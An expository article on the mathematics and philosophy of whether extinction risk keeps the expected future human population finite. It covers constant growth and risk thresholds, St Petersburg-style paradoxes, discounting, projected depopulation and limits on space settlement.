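# Whether extinction risk keeps the expected size of the future population finite

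## What it means for the expected future population to be finite

The expected future population measures how many people are still to live. To calculate it, one multiplies the population of each future year by the chance that extinction has not happened by then, and adds up the results. Philosophers and economists use this sum, or something close to it, to judge how much is at stake in decisions with long-term effects, such as how much to spend on preventing pandemics or asteroid impacts.

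In 2013, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario, which he called conservative, where one billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ person-years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calls this misleading because it leaves out how unlikely humanity may be to last a billion years.

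Bostrom's scenario has an end date, so its total cannot exceed 10¹⁸. Without an end date, the sum has infinitely many terms, and it is finite only if the chance of survival falls fast enough relative to population growth.

### The sum and its parts

Let N_t stand for the population in year t as long as extinction has not happened, and S_t for the survival probability, the chance that it has not happened by year t. The expected future population is then

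N₀S₀ + N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + N₃S₃ + …

where year 0 is the present and S₀ is 1. Extinction here means the end of all lives that count morally, so if minds other than human ones count, they must be gone too.

The survival probability, S_t, can be calculated from the yearly extinction risk, r, which is the chance of extinction in a given year if humanity has survived until then. If r is the same every year, S_t is (1 − r)^t. If r changes, S_t is the product of the values of (1 − r) for each year. Cumulative risk is the chance of extinction at some point within a stated period, and over the next t years it equals 1 − S_t.

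Suppose a colony keeps a steady population of 100 and faces a 10% risk of extinction each year. The present year contributes 100 person-years to the expected total. The colony has a 90% chance of reaching the next year, 81% of reaching the one after and 72.9% of reaching the third, so those years contribute 90, 81 and 72.9. The expected total over all four years is 343.9 person-years, compared with 400 for a colony with no extinction risk. The cumulative risk over the three yearly transitions is 27.1% rather than 30%, because each later risk applies only if the colony has survived the earlier ones.

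Small yearly risks accumulate in the same way. The *Stern Review*, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government, calculates that a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% gives a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, 0.5% gives 39%, and 1.5% gives 78%. The review adopts 0.1% but notes that even this seems high, because it would be remarkable for humanity to have lasted this long if the same risk had applied in the past.

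Thorstad objects to Bostrom's argument on the grounds that a small change in cumulative risk can require an enormous change in the risk of each period. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a cut in cumulative risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must drop to about two in a million (Thorstad puts it at 1.6 in a million; solving the equation gives 1.8). Thorstad cites estimates for the present century as high as fifteen or twenty percent.

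Thorstad also shows how much the survival factor reduces a forecast. In a 2017 study of biological risks, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed a population of ten billion for a million years, which comes to 10¹⁶ person-years, or 10¹² per century. If each century's person-years are multiplied by the chance of surviving that century and all earlier ones, with a risk of 20% per century, the sum is about 4 × 10¹², equivalent to four centuries of population instead of ten thousand. With a risk of 1% per century, the sum is about 10¹⁴, still only a hundredth of the forecast without risk.

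To measure the value of the future population rather than its size, we multiply each year's population by average welfare and by the probability of survival, then add up the years. The *Stern Review* uses a sum of this form, as does *The Paradox of Doom*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025), which calculates the expected welfare of a dynasty whose members gain welfare from what they consume. If welfare per person stays at one positive level, it only multiplies the sum by a constant, so the value is finite exactly when the expected population is. If welfare per person keeps rising, the value can be infinite even when the expected population is finite, and if it falls toward zero fast enough, the value can be finite even when the expected population is infinite. A life that is worse than nothing for the person who lives it counts as negative.

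### Certain extinction does not guarantee a finite sum

A sum with infinitely many terms is finite if the running total approaches a fixed number as more terms are added. For example, the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … approaches 2. Shrinking terms don't guarantee a finite sum, since the running total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … eventually passes any given number, though very slowly.

The expected future population can be infinite even if humanity is certain to die out one day and its actual future population is therefore finite. Suppose that a population of one billion doubles each period (a period might be a century), and that each period carries a one-half chance of extinction before the next begins. Extinction is then certain in the long run, because the chance of surviving it ten times is about one in a thousand, the chance of surviving it thirty times is about one in a billion, and the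 chance of surviving it forever is zero. But the population doubles each period as the chance of reaching that period halves, so every period adds one billion people to the expected total, which grows without limit.

| Period | Population if it survives (billions) | Survival probability | Contribution to the sum (billions) | Running total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
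| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1/1,048,576 | 1 | 21 |

Every period adds the same one billion to the expected total, because the population doubles while its chance of surviving halves. For other rates of growth and risk, whether the total is finite depends on the product (1 − r)(1 + n), where r is the extinction risk per period and n is the growth rate. Growiec and Prettner require this product to be below one, and in this example it is exactly one.

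The result looks less strange when we consider the possible histories separately. With probability 1/2, the population lasts one period and totals 1 billion people, counting each person once per period. With probability 1/4, it lasts two periods and totals 3 billion, and with probability 1/8, it lasts three and totals 7 billion. In general, a history of k periods has probability 1/2^k and contains 2^k − 1 billion people. The population lasts only two periods on average, and the total is at most 3 billion with probability 3/4. The expectation grows without limit because the rare long histories contain so many people. Only about one history in a million lasts more than 20 periods, but each of those contains at least two million billion people.

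These are very nearly the odds and prizes of the St Petersburg game, which comes from a puzzle Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in a 1713 letter. In the standard version, someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and if that takes k tosses, the player wins 2^k dollars. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected winnings, so they are 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, even though half of all players win just two dollars. The doubling population yields one unit less than the game in every case, which still leaves its expectation infinite.

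Some of the replies to the game also apply to populations. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that nobody can honestly offer it, since no bank has unlimited funds. Gabriel Cramér had already pointed out in 1728 that the expectation is finite if the value of the prizes has a ceiling. For a population, the ceiling is its carrying capacity, the largest number that a place and its resources can support at one time. Suppose the doubling stops at period 20, at about a million times the starting population, while the one-half risk continues. Periods 0 to 20 contribute 21 billion, and all later periods together add only 1 billion. Raising the limit about a thousandfold, which allows ten more doublings, increases the total from 22 billion to 32 billion. In this example, the total depends much more on whether there is a limit than on how high it is.

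Being fairly sure that population has a limit does not make its expected size finite, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's observation that any chance above zero of playing the game gives an infinite expectation, because a positive fraction of infinity is still infinity. If someone gives a fixed carrying capacity a probability of 99.9% and endless doubling at these odds a probability of 0.1%, their expected future population is infinite. To avoid that, they must give endless doubling a probability of exactly zero, or suppose that the risk in such a future would be higher.

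### Infinite futures, infinite expectations and undefined expectations

The expected future population can be infinite even if every possible history contains only finitely many people. Each history of the doubling population ends, but the average number of people across its histories is infinite. The expectation is also infinite if there is any positive probability that infinitely many people will live, for instance because extinction never comes.

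The distinction matters because an argument against one does not always apply to the other. In *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, Christian Tarsney and Hayden Wilkinson (2022) consider a universe that contains infinite value, where many theories that favour care for the far future seem to imply that no available option is better than any other. Denying that infinite amounts of value are possible might resolve that problem, but it does not resolve Bernoulli's game, in which every prize is finite. Wilkinson (2026) therefore sets infinite outcomes aside in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* and finds that problems remain.

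Wilkinson is concerned with undefined expectations, which have no value at all, not even an infinite one. The expected number of people can't be undefined in this way. No year has a negative population, so the running total never falls, and it must either approach a fixed number or grow without limit. Expected value can be undefined because lives can be bad. Suppose that the doubling population has an even chance of being happy in every period and an even chance of being equally miserable in every period. The happy histories contribute an infinite positive amount and the miserable ones an infinite negative amount, so the total depends on the order in which the histories are added. They cancel if each happy history is paired with its miserable counterpart, but adding three happy histories for each miserable one gives a total that grows without limit, even though every history is eventually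 included exactly once.

In 2004, Harris Nover and Alan Hájek used this principle to create the Pasadena game, a version of Bernoulli's game in which wins alternate with losses. The terms of its expected value sum to about 0.69 if they are added in the order of the coin tosses, but they can sum to half that, or to any other number, if they are added in a different order. Wilkinson argues that a future of isolated settlements that multiply would have the same problem, and proposes a way to compare options despite it.

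When comparing options, an infinite expectation is greater than every finite one, but an undefined expectation is not greater than, less than or equal to any other. An option with an undefined expectation therefore does not rank equal even to an exact copy of itself.

### Why finiteness matters to the total view

On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Combined with ranking by expected value, this gives the rule that we should choose whatever maximises the expected sum of lifetime well-being. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Johan Gustafsson, Dean Spears and Stéphane Zuber call this a standard principle for evaluating economic policy. Suppose the doubling population, with good lives throughout, can keep things as they are, add a billion happy people to the present period, or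 cut its risk of extinction from 50% to 40% in every period to come. All three options have an infinite expectation, so the rule ranks none above another, even though the last two seem to be clear improvements and the permanent cut in risk seems to be a very large one. The rule would also not count it as worse to raise the risk again from 40% to 45%.

The same ties appear among variants of the St Petersburg game. In the Petrograd game, which Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008, the player wins one dollar more than in the original at every outcome. In the Moscow game, the coin lands heads only 40% of the time, so long runs of tails and large prizes are more likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both games seem worth more than the original, but expected value cannot account for this. Colyvan suggested comparing two games outcome by outcome and averaging the differences,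 which puts Petrograd ahead of the original by exactly one dollar.

If only some options have an infinite expectation, the total view ranks an option with a minute chance of endless doubling above every option with a finite expectation, including one that would certainly save a billion lives. And since few policies completely rule out endless doubling, most real options may have infinite expectations and so tie again. Someone who holds the total view and goes by expected value can therefore get advice about the long run only if the expected future population is finite.

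Whether the expected population is finite matters less on other views. One average view, as Gustafsson and colleagues define it, ranks options by the expected average welfare of everyone ever born, and an average cannot exceed the welfare of the best life. Growiec and Prettner consider a variant that takes the average within each period and adds up the periods. Population size then no longer affects the sum, and the doubling example, with one unit of welfare per person, comes to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If value is bounded, its expectation is also finite, because no future can be worth more than the bound, however many people it contains. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a rational agent's utility must be bounded, partly because of Bernoulli's game. Others would ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the threshold at one in ten thousand, which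 would give the doubling population an expected total of about 12 billion.

Discounting future welfare can also keep the sum finite, if the discount rate is higher than the growth rate that remains after accounting for extinction risk. In the doubling example, extinction risk cancels all the growth, so any constant discount rate is enough. If each period's welfare counts for 1% less than that of the period before, the sum is 100 billion. Growiec and Prettner expect that further reasons to discount, beyond death and extinction, would usually keep the sum finite. The *Stern Review* discounts the welfare of future generations only for the chance that they will never exist, which S already includes.

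## A population that grows, holds steady or shrinks at a constant rate

The simplest model of the future has a constant yearly growth rate, n, and a constant yearly extinction risk, r. The doubling population was one example, in which growth and risk balanced exactly. For any other pair of constant rates, one inequality determines whether the expected future population is finite, and if it is, a short formula gives its size.

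### The threshold

A population that starts at N₀ and grows by a fraction n each year reaches N₀(1 + n)^t in year t if it survives. It survives that long with probability (1 − r)^t, so year t contributes N₀q^t to the expected total, where q = (1 − r)(1 + n) is the ratio of each year's contribution to the previous year's.

To add up the years from 0 to T, let

A = 1 + q + q² + … + q^T

and multiply both sides by q, which gives qA = q + q² + … + q^(T+1). Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything except the 1 and the q^(T+1), so (1 − q)A = 1 − q^(T+1). The expected total up to year T is then

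N₀(1 − q^(T+1)) / (1 − q).

If q is below 1, q^(T+1) shrinks to zero as T increases, and the total approaches N₀/(1 − q). If q is exactly 1, every year adds N₀, and if q is above 1, every year adds more than the last. The sum is therefore finite exactly when (1 − r)(1 + n) is below 1, as Growiec and Prettner require. Multiplying out the brackets turns 1 − q into r(1 + n) − n, so the finite total is

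N₀ / (r(1 + n) − n)

and the condition becomes r > n/(1 + n).

Suppose the population grows by 1% a year. The expected total is then finite only if the yearly extinction risk is above 0.99%. At a risk of 2%, the total is about 98 person-years for each person alive today. For a world of eight billion people, that is about 780 billion person-years, or roughly ten billion lives of eighty years. At a risk of 1%, the total rises to 10,000 person-years for each person alive today, and at 0.9% it is infinite.

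| Yearly extinction risk | First 1,000 years | First 10,000 years | First 100,000 years | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 1% | 952 | 6,321 | just under 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.9% | 1,630 | 9.8 million | 3.5 × 10⁴² | infinite |

*Expected person-years as a multiple of the present population, with growth of 1% a year.*

For the first thousand years, the totals for annual risks of 1% and 0.9% differ by less than a factor of two. Almost all of the difference comes from later times, which humanity is very unlikely to reach. Even in the finite case, half of the total of 10,000 comes from after year 6,930. The chance of surviving that long at a risk of 1% a year is about 6 in 10³¹, and the population by then would be about 9 × 10²⁹ times today's. Earth could not hold that many people, because human bodies would outweigh the planet after about 3,000 years of 1% growth.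 The formula is sound, but its inputs are not believable over such a long period. If growth eventually stops, n is zero from then on, and any constant risk above zero makes the sum finite.

The threshold is easier to compare with published estimates when stated as a risk per century. The chance of surviving a century must be less than 1 divided by the factor by which the population would grow in that century. Growth of 1% a year multiplies a population by 2.7 in a hundred years, so the chance of survival must be below 37% and the extinction risk above 63%.

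| Yearly growth | Yearly risk needed | Risk needed per century |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | above 1.96% | above 86% |
| 1% | above 0.99% | above 63% |
| 0.5% | above 0.498% | above 39% |
| 0.1% | above 0.0999% | above 9.5% |
| 0.01% | above 0.01% (very nearly) | above 1% |

Few estimates of extinction risk are high enough to offset growth of 1% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, which includes disasters that ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone. If every century carried an extinction risk of one in six, the sum would be finite only for growth below about 0.18% a year. With the 0.1% yearly risk in the *Stern Review*, growth would have to be about 0.1% a year or less.

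In a footnote, Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their condition may fail if extinction risk is very low. It also fails at much higher risks. With growth of 1% a year, even a 50% chance of extinction every century is too low to meet it. They rely on other reasons for discounting to make up the difference, and the rates they report are easily high enough. Macroeconomic models typically discount by about 5% a year, and the average in experiments with individuals is about 33%. But those rates largely reflect impatience, which anyone who counts future lives equally has already rejected as a reason for discounting.

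### Growing welfare, partial weight and changing rates

If welfare per person grows at a constant rate g, it affects the sum in the same way as population growth, and the total value is finite when (1 − r)(1 + n)(1 + g) is below 1. The threshold for extinction risk is the same whether welfare rises by 1% a year in a steady population or the population grows by 1% a year at constant welfare. If both grow by 1%, the threshold rises to 1.97% a year, or 86% per century. Steady economic growth does not raise the threshold if each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, because welfare then rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage.

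Giving population size less than full weight lowers the extinction risk needed to keep the sum finite when the population is growing. Growiec and Prettner set this weight with a parameter θ, which runs from 0, where only average welfare in each period matters, to 1, where total welfare does. The sum is finite if (1 − r)(1 + n)^θ is below 1. With θ at one half, a population four times as large counts only twice as much, and growth of 1% a year requires a risk above 0.5% a year, or 39% per century. If the population is growing, every positive risk is sufficient only when θ = 0. Growiec and Prettner also calculate the sum for a genetic lineage. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so births make up for only part of the loss from deaths, and the sum for a population of constant size is finite even without extinction risk.

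If growth and risk vary from year to year, the contribution of year t is N₀ times the product of all the yearly values of (1 − r)(1 + n) up to then. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so whether the contributions have a finite sum depends on the long-run average of ln(1 − r) + ln(1 + n). If this average is negative, the contributions eventually shrink at least as fast as the terms of some convergent geometric series, so their sum is finite. If it is positive, the sum is infinite. When the rates are small, the average is negative roughly when average risk exceeds average growth. If the average is exactly zero, as it is for a steady population whose risk falls toward zero, it doesn't determine whether the sum is finite.

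Temporary growth therefore changes the size of the sum but not whether it is finite. Suppose the population grows by 1% a year for 200 years and then holds steady forever, with a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% throughout. The growth far outweighs the risk during those 200 years, but the expected total is still finite, at about 6,500 times the present population. Without the growth, it would be 1,000 times the present population.

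When growth is random, the expected population depends on the average growth factor, not the average of its logarithm. Suppose the population either doubles or halves each generation, with equal odds. The logarithms average zero, so the doublings and halvings roughly cancel in a typical history. But the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, so without extinction the expected population grows by 25% a generation. The expected total over all generations is therefore finite only if the extinction risk is above 20% per generation.

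### Extinction risk as a discount rate

Some economists use the factor (1 − r)^t, which has the same form as a standard discount factor, to discount the future, and they call this extinction discounting. In 1928, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones. Extinction discounting avoids this objection because it gives a future person's welfare less weight only to the extent that the person may never exist.

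The choice of rate makes a large difference. The *Stern Review* uses 0.1% a year, at which welfare in a thousand years has 37% of the weight of welfare today. At 2% a year, which is ordinary in economic models, a life that starts 35 years from now has half the weight of one that starts today. Even 0.1% is a strong assumption if it applies forever, because it implies that humanity has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another ten thousand years, about the time since farming began.

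Growiec and Prettner explain why a whole society should discount for extinction but not for the deaths of individuals. A purely selfish person discounts future consumption for both, because it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. If their yearly risk of dying is 1.25% and humanity's extinction risk is 0.1%, they discount by about 1.35% a year. People who care equally about all their descendants discount by only the 0.1% if their family's size stays constant, because births offset individual deaths but not extinction.

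Extinction discounting also resolves a problem about fairness between generations. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi proposed that we judge a society as if we had an equal chance of being any of its members. With infinitely many possible people, this is impossible, because equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1. We can instead make the chance of being a particular person proportional to the chance that their generation will exist. The chance of being someone who lives in year t is then proportional to N_tS_t, and these chances can add up to 1 only if the sum of N_tS_t over all years, which is the expected future population, is finite. If it is, and if there are limits to how good or bad a life can be, the total welfare to be maximised is also finite.

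A fixed extinction discount rate suits decisions that barely affect survival, such as whether to build a dam. Policies meant to prevent extinction change r, so r can't serve as a fixed rate for judging them.

### A steady population and the value of reducing risk

If the population holds steady, the expected total is N₀/r. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, this is a thousand years' worth of the present population. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad uses a version of this model, which he credits to Ord, to measure the value of preventing extinction. He counts in centuries, so in his model r is the risk per century and v is the value of one century of human life. A century counts only if humanity survives it, including the present one, and the expected value of the future is

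v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four times as much as a single century if the extinction risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving the century then rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, or v/r in total. The reduction is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century, and removing all risk for the next ten centuries is worth ten.

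Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction risk is high should not expect preventing it to have astronomical value. Measuring the reduction in percentage points strengthens this conclusion, because removing a tenth of a point is worth a hundred times more at a risk of 0.2% than at 20%. Permanent reductions are worth more. Cutting the risk of every century by a fraction f adds f/(1 − f) × v/r. At a risk of 20%, a cut of one-tenth adds only five-ninths of a century's value, and a cut of nine-tenths adds the value of 45 centuries. Eliminating the risk in every century would have infinite value, though Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve it.

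He also lets the value of each century grow. If the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one and the hundredth a hundred times as much, the expected value is v(1 − r)/r². If value grows with the square of time, it is v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³. Both are finite for any constant risk above zero, because growth of this kind slows down in percentage terms while the risk does not. Compared with a steady population, such growth makes the result much more sensitive to the level of risk:

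| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

*Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.*

Growiec and Prettner go further and argue that acknowledging extinction risk weakens the incentive to reduce it. A higher r makes people discount the future more heavily, so long-term investments, including those in survival, become less attractive. A society whose risk rises also becomes less patient, which makes it harder to bring the risk back down. They allow one exception, when people believe that a particular measure would lower the risk, in which case people could approve the measure and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time.

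That exception covers nearly every measure anyone would propose to prevent extinction. Their model treats extinction risk as fixed and includes no way to reduce it, so the claim about prevention is an inference from how people would treat long-term investments in general. That inference is reasonable for a dam or a pension fund. For measures that do lower r, Thorstad's calculation is more directly relevant, and its result depends on how a given budget reduces the risk. A higher estimate of this century's risk weakens the case for spending the money if the budget removes a fixed number of percentage points, but not if it halves the risk whatever the starting level.

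Growth strengthens the second effect. If the population grows by 1% a year, permanently cutting the yearly risk from 3% to 2% raises the expected total from 49 to 98 times the present population. A further cut to 1% raises it to 10,000 times, and a cut to 0.9% makes it infinite.

### A shrinking population

If the population shrinks at a constant rate, the sum is finite even without extinction risk. Setting r to zero in the formula gives N₀/(−n), so a population that shrinks by 0.7% a year has an expected total of about 143 times its present size.

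Demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking this century. A population replaces itself if women have about 2.05 children each on average. This is slightly more than two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and a few children die young. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) reported that two-thirds of people lived in countries where fertility was below that level. The United Nations projections it used showed the population peaking in the 2080s and fertility at 1.86 children per woman by 2100. Two other research groups expected an earlier peak, in the 2060s or 2070s, and fertility of about 1.67 by 2100.

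Geruso and Spears used the UN's central projection up to 2100, then assumed that every country would move over a few decades to the same low fertility rate and stay there. They found that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion births so far. The exact fertility rate makes little difference.

| Children per woman | Where this was typical | Share of all human births still to come | Year when births fall below 10 million |
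|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 23% | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 18% | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 15% | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 14% | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 14% | 2270 |

The constant-rate formula gives a similar answer. At 1.66 children per woman, each generation is about 81% as large as the one before, which is a decline of about 0.7% a year if generations are thirty years apart. If annual births had fallen at that rate forever, starting from roughly 140 million in 2022, they would have added up to 20 billion. The detailed projection is somewhat higher because births decline more slowly at first. The philosopher William MacAskill illustrated the possible future by multiplying ten billion people by the 500 million years for which Earth may remain habitable. That allows for 50 quadrillion lives, whereas Geruso and Spears project 20 to 30 billion.

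In the formula, a shrinking population never reaches zero, but at 0.7% a year ten billion people would fall to one person in about 3,300 years. Geruso and Spears do not expect the decline to continue to the last couple, but they worry that a population of a few million or a few hundred million might not survive a disaster that a larger one could withstand. If so, r rises as the population falls, and treating r as independent of population size makes the expected total too high.

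They call depopulation a risk, not a certainty. As evidence for it, they cite 27 countries with reliable records where women born in 1950 or later had fewer than 1.9 children on average over their lifetimes. In none of them has the average since risen above two. They find no force that would hold fertility at replacement level, since each family chooses only its own size. The UN's forecasting record also supports them over shorter periods, as its 1990 projection for 2025 was only 3.6% off. But forecasting a few decades ahead is easier than forecasting the next thousand years, because most of the future parents have already been born.

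### Whether a smaller population would recover

A catastrophe that kills many people but not everyone could also leave the population smaller. The usual argument for giving priority to preventing extinction relies partly on the population later recovering, which would make the loss temporary. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 2025, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) examine whether standard fertility models predict such a recovery.

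In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. If half of all people die, the survivors have twice as much land each. They become richer and have more children until the population is back at its limit. If social norms determine family size instead, the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the population stays at half of what it would have been. In the Barro–Becker model, which economists often use to study modern fertility, higher wages let people afford more children but also increase the income they lose by taking time off work to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration of this model, the population partially recovers if the catastrophe kills less than about 13% of people. If it kills more, the long-run loss is proportionally greater than the initial one.

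The prospects for recovery are worse if a catastrophe also destroys capital. If a war kills half of all people and destroys half the factories and houses, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages and wealth per person don't change, so nothing in the models would raise fertility. In a later summary of the chapter, Alexandrie adds that the population doesn't recover even in the Malthusian model if natural resources are destroyed in the same proportion.

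A permanent loss of half the population replaces N₀ with N₀/2 and leaves n and r unchanged. The expected total halves if it was finite and stays infinite if it was not. Alexandrie and Eden need it to be finite because they rank catastrophes by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. This ratio is 1 for both extinction and the war that halves the population. They assume that governments, which care mainly about present lives, have already allocated their spending so that an extra dollar would help present people equally whichever danger it was spent on. On that assumption, preventing the war is as cost-effective as preventing extinction.

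Alexandrie and Eden illustrate the argument with a calculation about malaria nets. Saving a life with nets costs about $5,000, and providing the person with an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. A donation of $100 therefore pays for about 0.0022 of a life, which permanently enlarges a population of eight billion by a tiny fraction. If we expect 10²⁴ future lives, that fraction amounts to 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives, over a thousand times more than an existing estimate of what $100 would achieve if spent on preventing pandemics. They warn against taking this literally, since the Barro–Becker model would have to hold indefinitely. It would also have to hold in a world where the expected number of future lives really is 10²⁴, which is hard to reconcile with today's low fertility.

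They consider the Malthusian model a poor description of modern societies, where fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. But they say it could become accurate again if machine labour expands until energy or land runs short, or if natural selection favours people who want large families. A return to Malthusian conditions would help keep the expected population finite, because a population at a fixed resource limit has a long-run growth rate of zero.

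Selection for large families is also the main objection to projecting a decline far into the future. Over a long enough period, the fastest-growing group comes to make up most of the population, however small it starts. Suppose that one person in a thousand is in a group that grows by 1% a year, while everyone else declines by 0.7%. The group becomes a majority after about 400 years, and from then on its growth rate determines whether the sum is finite.

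Geruso and Spears reply that such a group must keep both its high fertility and its children. High fertility used to mean six children per woman and now often means two and a half. A group averaging six can lose more than half of its children to the wider society and still grow, but one averaging two and a half must keep at least 82% of them. Studies find that children resemble their parents only weakly in family size. In populations with fewer than three children per woman, differences in fertility between families raise the overall rate by only about 4% on average, which is too little to prevent a decline. In one simulation, a small group with consistently very high fertility takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

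These replies make a rebound unlikely in the next few centuries, the period Geruso and Spears are concerned with. They have much less bearing on an endless future, where seven centuries is a short delay and a single group that keeps growing is enough to reverse the result. Geruso and Spears don't rule out a reversal either, and cite a forecast with a 90% chance that global fertility stays below replacement until 2300.

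Even a 10% chance that the population stops declining can contribute much of the expected total. Suppose the yearly extinction risk is 0.1%, with a 90% chance that the population declines by 0.7% a year forever and a 10% chance that it holds steady. The expected total is 125 times the present population if it declines and 1,000 times if it holds steady. The average weighted by probability is about 213 times, and almost half of that comes from the less likely future. If the population in that future instead grew by 0.2% a year forever, the expected total would be infinite, even with a 90% chance of permanent decline.

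## Settlement of space at a limited speed

A population that grew by 1% a year would outgrow Earth within a few thousand years, so the infinite totals in the constant-rate model depend on people settling other planets. Even with settlement, growth at a constant percentage could not last. If nothing travels faster than light and each cubic light-year of space supports a limited number of people, the population can grow at most with the cube of time. Any constant extinction risk above zero then keeps the expected total finite.

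### Why the growth rate has to fall

Suppose settlers leave Earth in all directions at a fixed speed s. After t years they occupy a sphere of radius st and volume (4/3)πs³t³. If they fill it at a constant density, the population is proportional to t³. It never stops growing, but its yearly growth rate is about 3/t, which is 1% after 300 years, 0.1% after 3,000 years and 0.0001% after three million. The growth rate eventually drops below the yearly extinction risk, however small that risk is.

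For the population to keep growing by a fraction n each year at the same density, the radius of the sphere it occupies must grow by about n/3 a year. The edge has to move faster as the sphere grows, and it would have to move at the speed of light at a radius of 3/n light-years, or 300 light-years for growth of 1% a year. Colin McInnes named this limit the "light cage" in 2002. According to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011), he calculated that a sphere starting at the size of Earth would reach it after 8,000 years. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same reasoning to energy use and get the same radius. Their formula gives a date only about 4,400 years away, because they start from today's energy use and count the output of the stars within reach.

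Slower ships make the cage much smaller but end growth only a little sooner. At 1% of the speed of light, the cage has a radius of three light-years, which is less than the distance to the nearest star, and 1% growth has to end after about 6,700 years instead of 8,000.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes two outcomes that McInnes imagined, either a collapse that drives the civilisation extinct or a coordinated decision to slow down. Growth could also slow gradually as new land becomes scarcer. Percentage growth cannot continue in any of these cases.

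The argument depends on both the speed limit and the density limit. Without a speed limit, the settled region could keep growing by 1% a year, and the expected total would again be finite only if the yearly risk was above n/(1 + n). Raising the speed limit would not have this effect, because the population would still grow with the cube of time. A limit of ten times the speed of light, for example, could make the population at each date a thousand times larger.

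If density had no limit, the population could grow by 1% a year forever without leaving Earth, and the same threshold would return. Density can rise for a long time without bringing the threshold back. If it rises in proportion to t², for example, the population grows with t⁵, and the total is still finite at any constant risk.

Physics gives good reasons to expect a density limit. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings at 3 × 10⁴² kilograms, enough for 4 × 10⁴⁰ human bodies if all of it became people. At 1% annual growth, today's population would reach that number in about 7,100 years, and in that time light crosses less than a tenth of the galaxy. Much smaller minds would only postpone the limit. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the space accessible within 100,000 years could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits of information.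 Even if a mind needed only one bit, 1% annual growth would use up that storage in about 29,000 years. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2020) cites a similar calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, who found that computing power could not keep doubling at its historical pace for more than 600 years, even if a civilisation spread at the speed of light.

Sandberg and Manheim accept that current physics may be wrong, but point out that past discoveries have tended to tighten physical limits. In an online discussion of *the upper limit of value*, one commenter put the chance that physics is wrong about these limits at more than 0.1%. If that 0.1% includes any chance of endless percentage growth that outpaces extinction risk, the expected population is infinite despite the cubic limit, as it was with a small chance of endless doubling.

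### The total under cubic growth

With a constant yearly risk r, the chance of surviving t years is close to e^(−rt), which is the continuous version of (1 − r)^t. If the population is proportional to t^k, the expected total is proportional to

∫ t^k e^(−rt) dt = k!/r^(k+1)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. When k is 0, it equals 1/r, which is the result for a steady population. For each higher power, integration by parts gives k/r times the integral for the power below it. For cubic growth, the integral is therefore 6/r⁴. It is finite for every power, because e^(−rt) eventually shrinks faster than any power of t grows.

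Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* sets up the same calculation as a sum over separate years. For cubic growth, that sum is (1 − r)(6 − 6r + r²)/r⁴, which is about 2% less than 6/r⁴ at a yearly risk of 1%. The difference is smaller at lower risks.

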